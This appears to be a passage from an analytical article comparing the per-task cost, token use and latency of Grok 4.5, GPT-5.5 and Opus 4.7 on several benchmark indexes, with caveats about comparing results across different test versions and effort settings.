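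The last column is cost divided by tokens. The same article also gives Grok 4.5's cost as $2.59, but both figures are about half of GPT-5.5's cost.

Grok 4.5 used 69% fewer tokens than GPT-5.5 but cost only 51% less. It therefore cost more per token, even though its list prices for new input and output are at least 60% lower. The likely reason is that when an agent takes fewer steps, most of the tokens it saves are reread cached text, the cheapest kind, so new input and output make up more of the total.

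The article gives no cost for Opus 4.7. In April, Artificial Analysis found that running its Intelligence Index cost about 30% less with GPT-5.5 at xhigh than with Opus 4.7 at max. If the same ratio held on the Coding Agent Index, Opus 4.7 would cost about $7.20 per task, almost three times as much as Grok 4.5. The true figure could be quite different, because the April test had different tasks and Artificial Analysis wasn't yet counting cache discounts when it tested Opus 4.7.

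On the July Intelligence Index, Grok 4.5 cost $0.31 and used about 14,000 output tokens per task. Those tokens cost only about 8 cents, so most of the cost came from input, even though the index includes many single-answer questions. Sonnet 5 at max effort cost five times as much and scored slightly lower. Grok 4.5 used over 60% fewer output tokens than Opus 4.8, which therefore used more than 35,000 per task.

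At its August speed, Grok 4.5 takes about 4 minutes to write 14,000 tokens. Opus 4.7 at max would need about 11.5 minutes, almost three times as long, if it wrote 35,000 tokens as its successor did. This is the best available estimate of how much sooner Grok 4.5 finishes, and it makes "much faster" a fair description, but it relies on a token count for a different model. It also leaves out the time tools take to run, which doesn't depend on how fast the model writes.

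In the later version 4.3 of the index, Grok 4.5's cost rose to $1.04 per task, with 27,000 output tokens and almost 8 minutes of writing time. Its list prices for input and output hadn't changed, so the increase must come mainly from longer tasks. Neither costs nor scores can be compared across versions of the index.

Vals AI's figures have the same problem:

| Model | Cost per test | Latency |
|---|---|---|
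| Grok 4.5 (high) | $2.46 | 15 min 44 s |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | $4.81 | 17 min 36 s |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | Not listed | 283 min 33 s |

Grok 4.5's figures are from Vals AI's autumn page, and GPT-5.5's are from Vals AI's *GPT 5.5*, which used an earlier and easier version of the Vals Index. Grok 4.5 cost about half as much as GPT-5.5 even on the harder version, so its cost advantage would probably be at least as large if both ran the same version. The 11% difference in latency is too small to rely on when the tests differ.

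The latency for Opus 4.7 in Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) is 18 times Grok 4.5's. Opus 4.7 has no rank on the current Vals Index, so its latency probably comes from a different set of tests. The ratio is therefore not evidence that Grok 4.5 is 18 times faster.

### Score against cost at different effort settings

Most of these results compare Grok 4.5 with rivals running at or near their maximum effort setting. Plotting each model's score against its cost at every effort setting is a fairer test.

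Lower effort settings can save a lot of money. In April, more than two months before Grok 4.5 came out, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5 at medium effort matched Opus 4.7 at max effort on its Intelligence Index for about $1,200 instead of $4,800. At low effort, GPT-5.5 scored about the same as Opus 4.7 with reasoning turned off, for about $500 instead of $1,000.

GPT-5.5 at medium effort might be cheaper than Grok 4.5 for coding. In the April results, it cost about 36% as much at medium as at xhigh. The same reduction on the Coding Agent Index would bring GPT-5.5 from $5.07 to about $1.80 per task, compared with $2.49 for Grok 4.5. Its score would also fall, but the April results are not enough to estimate by how much. Lowering Grok 4.5's effort setting may save less, since on CursorBench it generated only about a quarter more tokens at high effort than at low.

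In July, Artificial Analysis plotted models' Intelligence Index scores against their cost. Grok 4.5 was on the Pareto frontier, meaning no model in the comparison had both a higher score and a lower cost. It was also on the frontier for each of the index's three agentic tests. The firm tests GPT-5.5 at five effort settings, so the comparison probably included the cheaper ones. That would make the result stronger evidence of good value than a comparison with rivals at full effort, but each model on the frontier offers a different balance between score and cost.

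The Decoder's *Grok 4.5 is so cheap compared to Fable 5 and GPT 5.5* (2026) suggested that the price difference might make gaps in benchmark scores unimportant, but that depends on how much a failed task costs. Grok 4.5 saves $2.58 per task compared with GPT-5.5 on the Coding Agent Index. If each failed task costs $50 of an engineer's time, GPT-5.5 is cheaper overall if it solves at least about 5 more tasks per 100 than Grok 4.5. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.5 led Grok 4.5 by 2 points when each model ran in its maker's harness and by 14 when both ran in the same harness.
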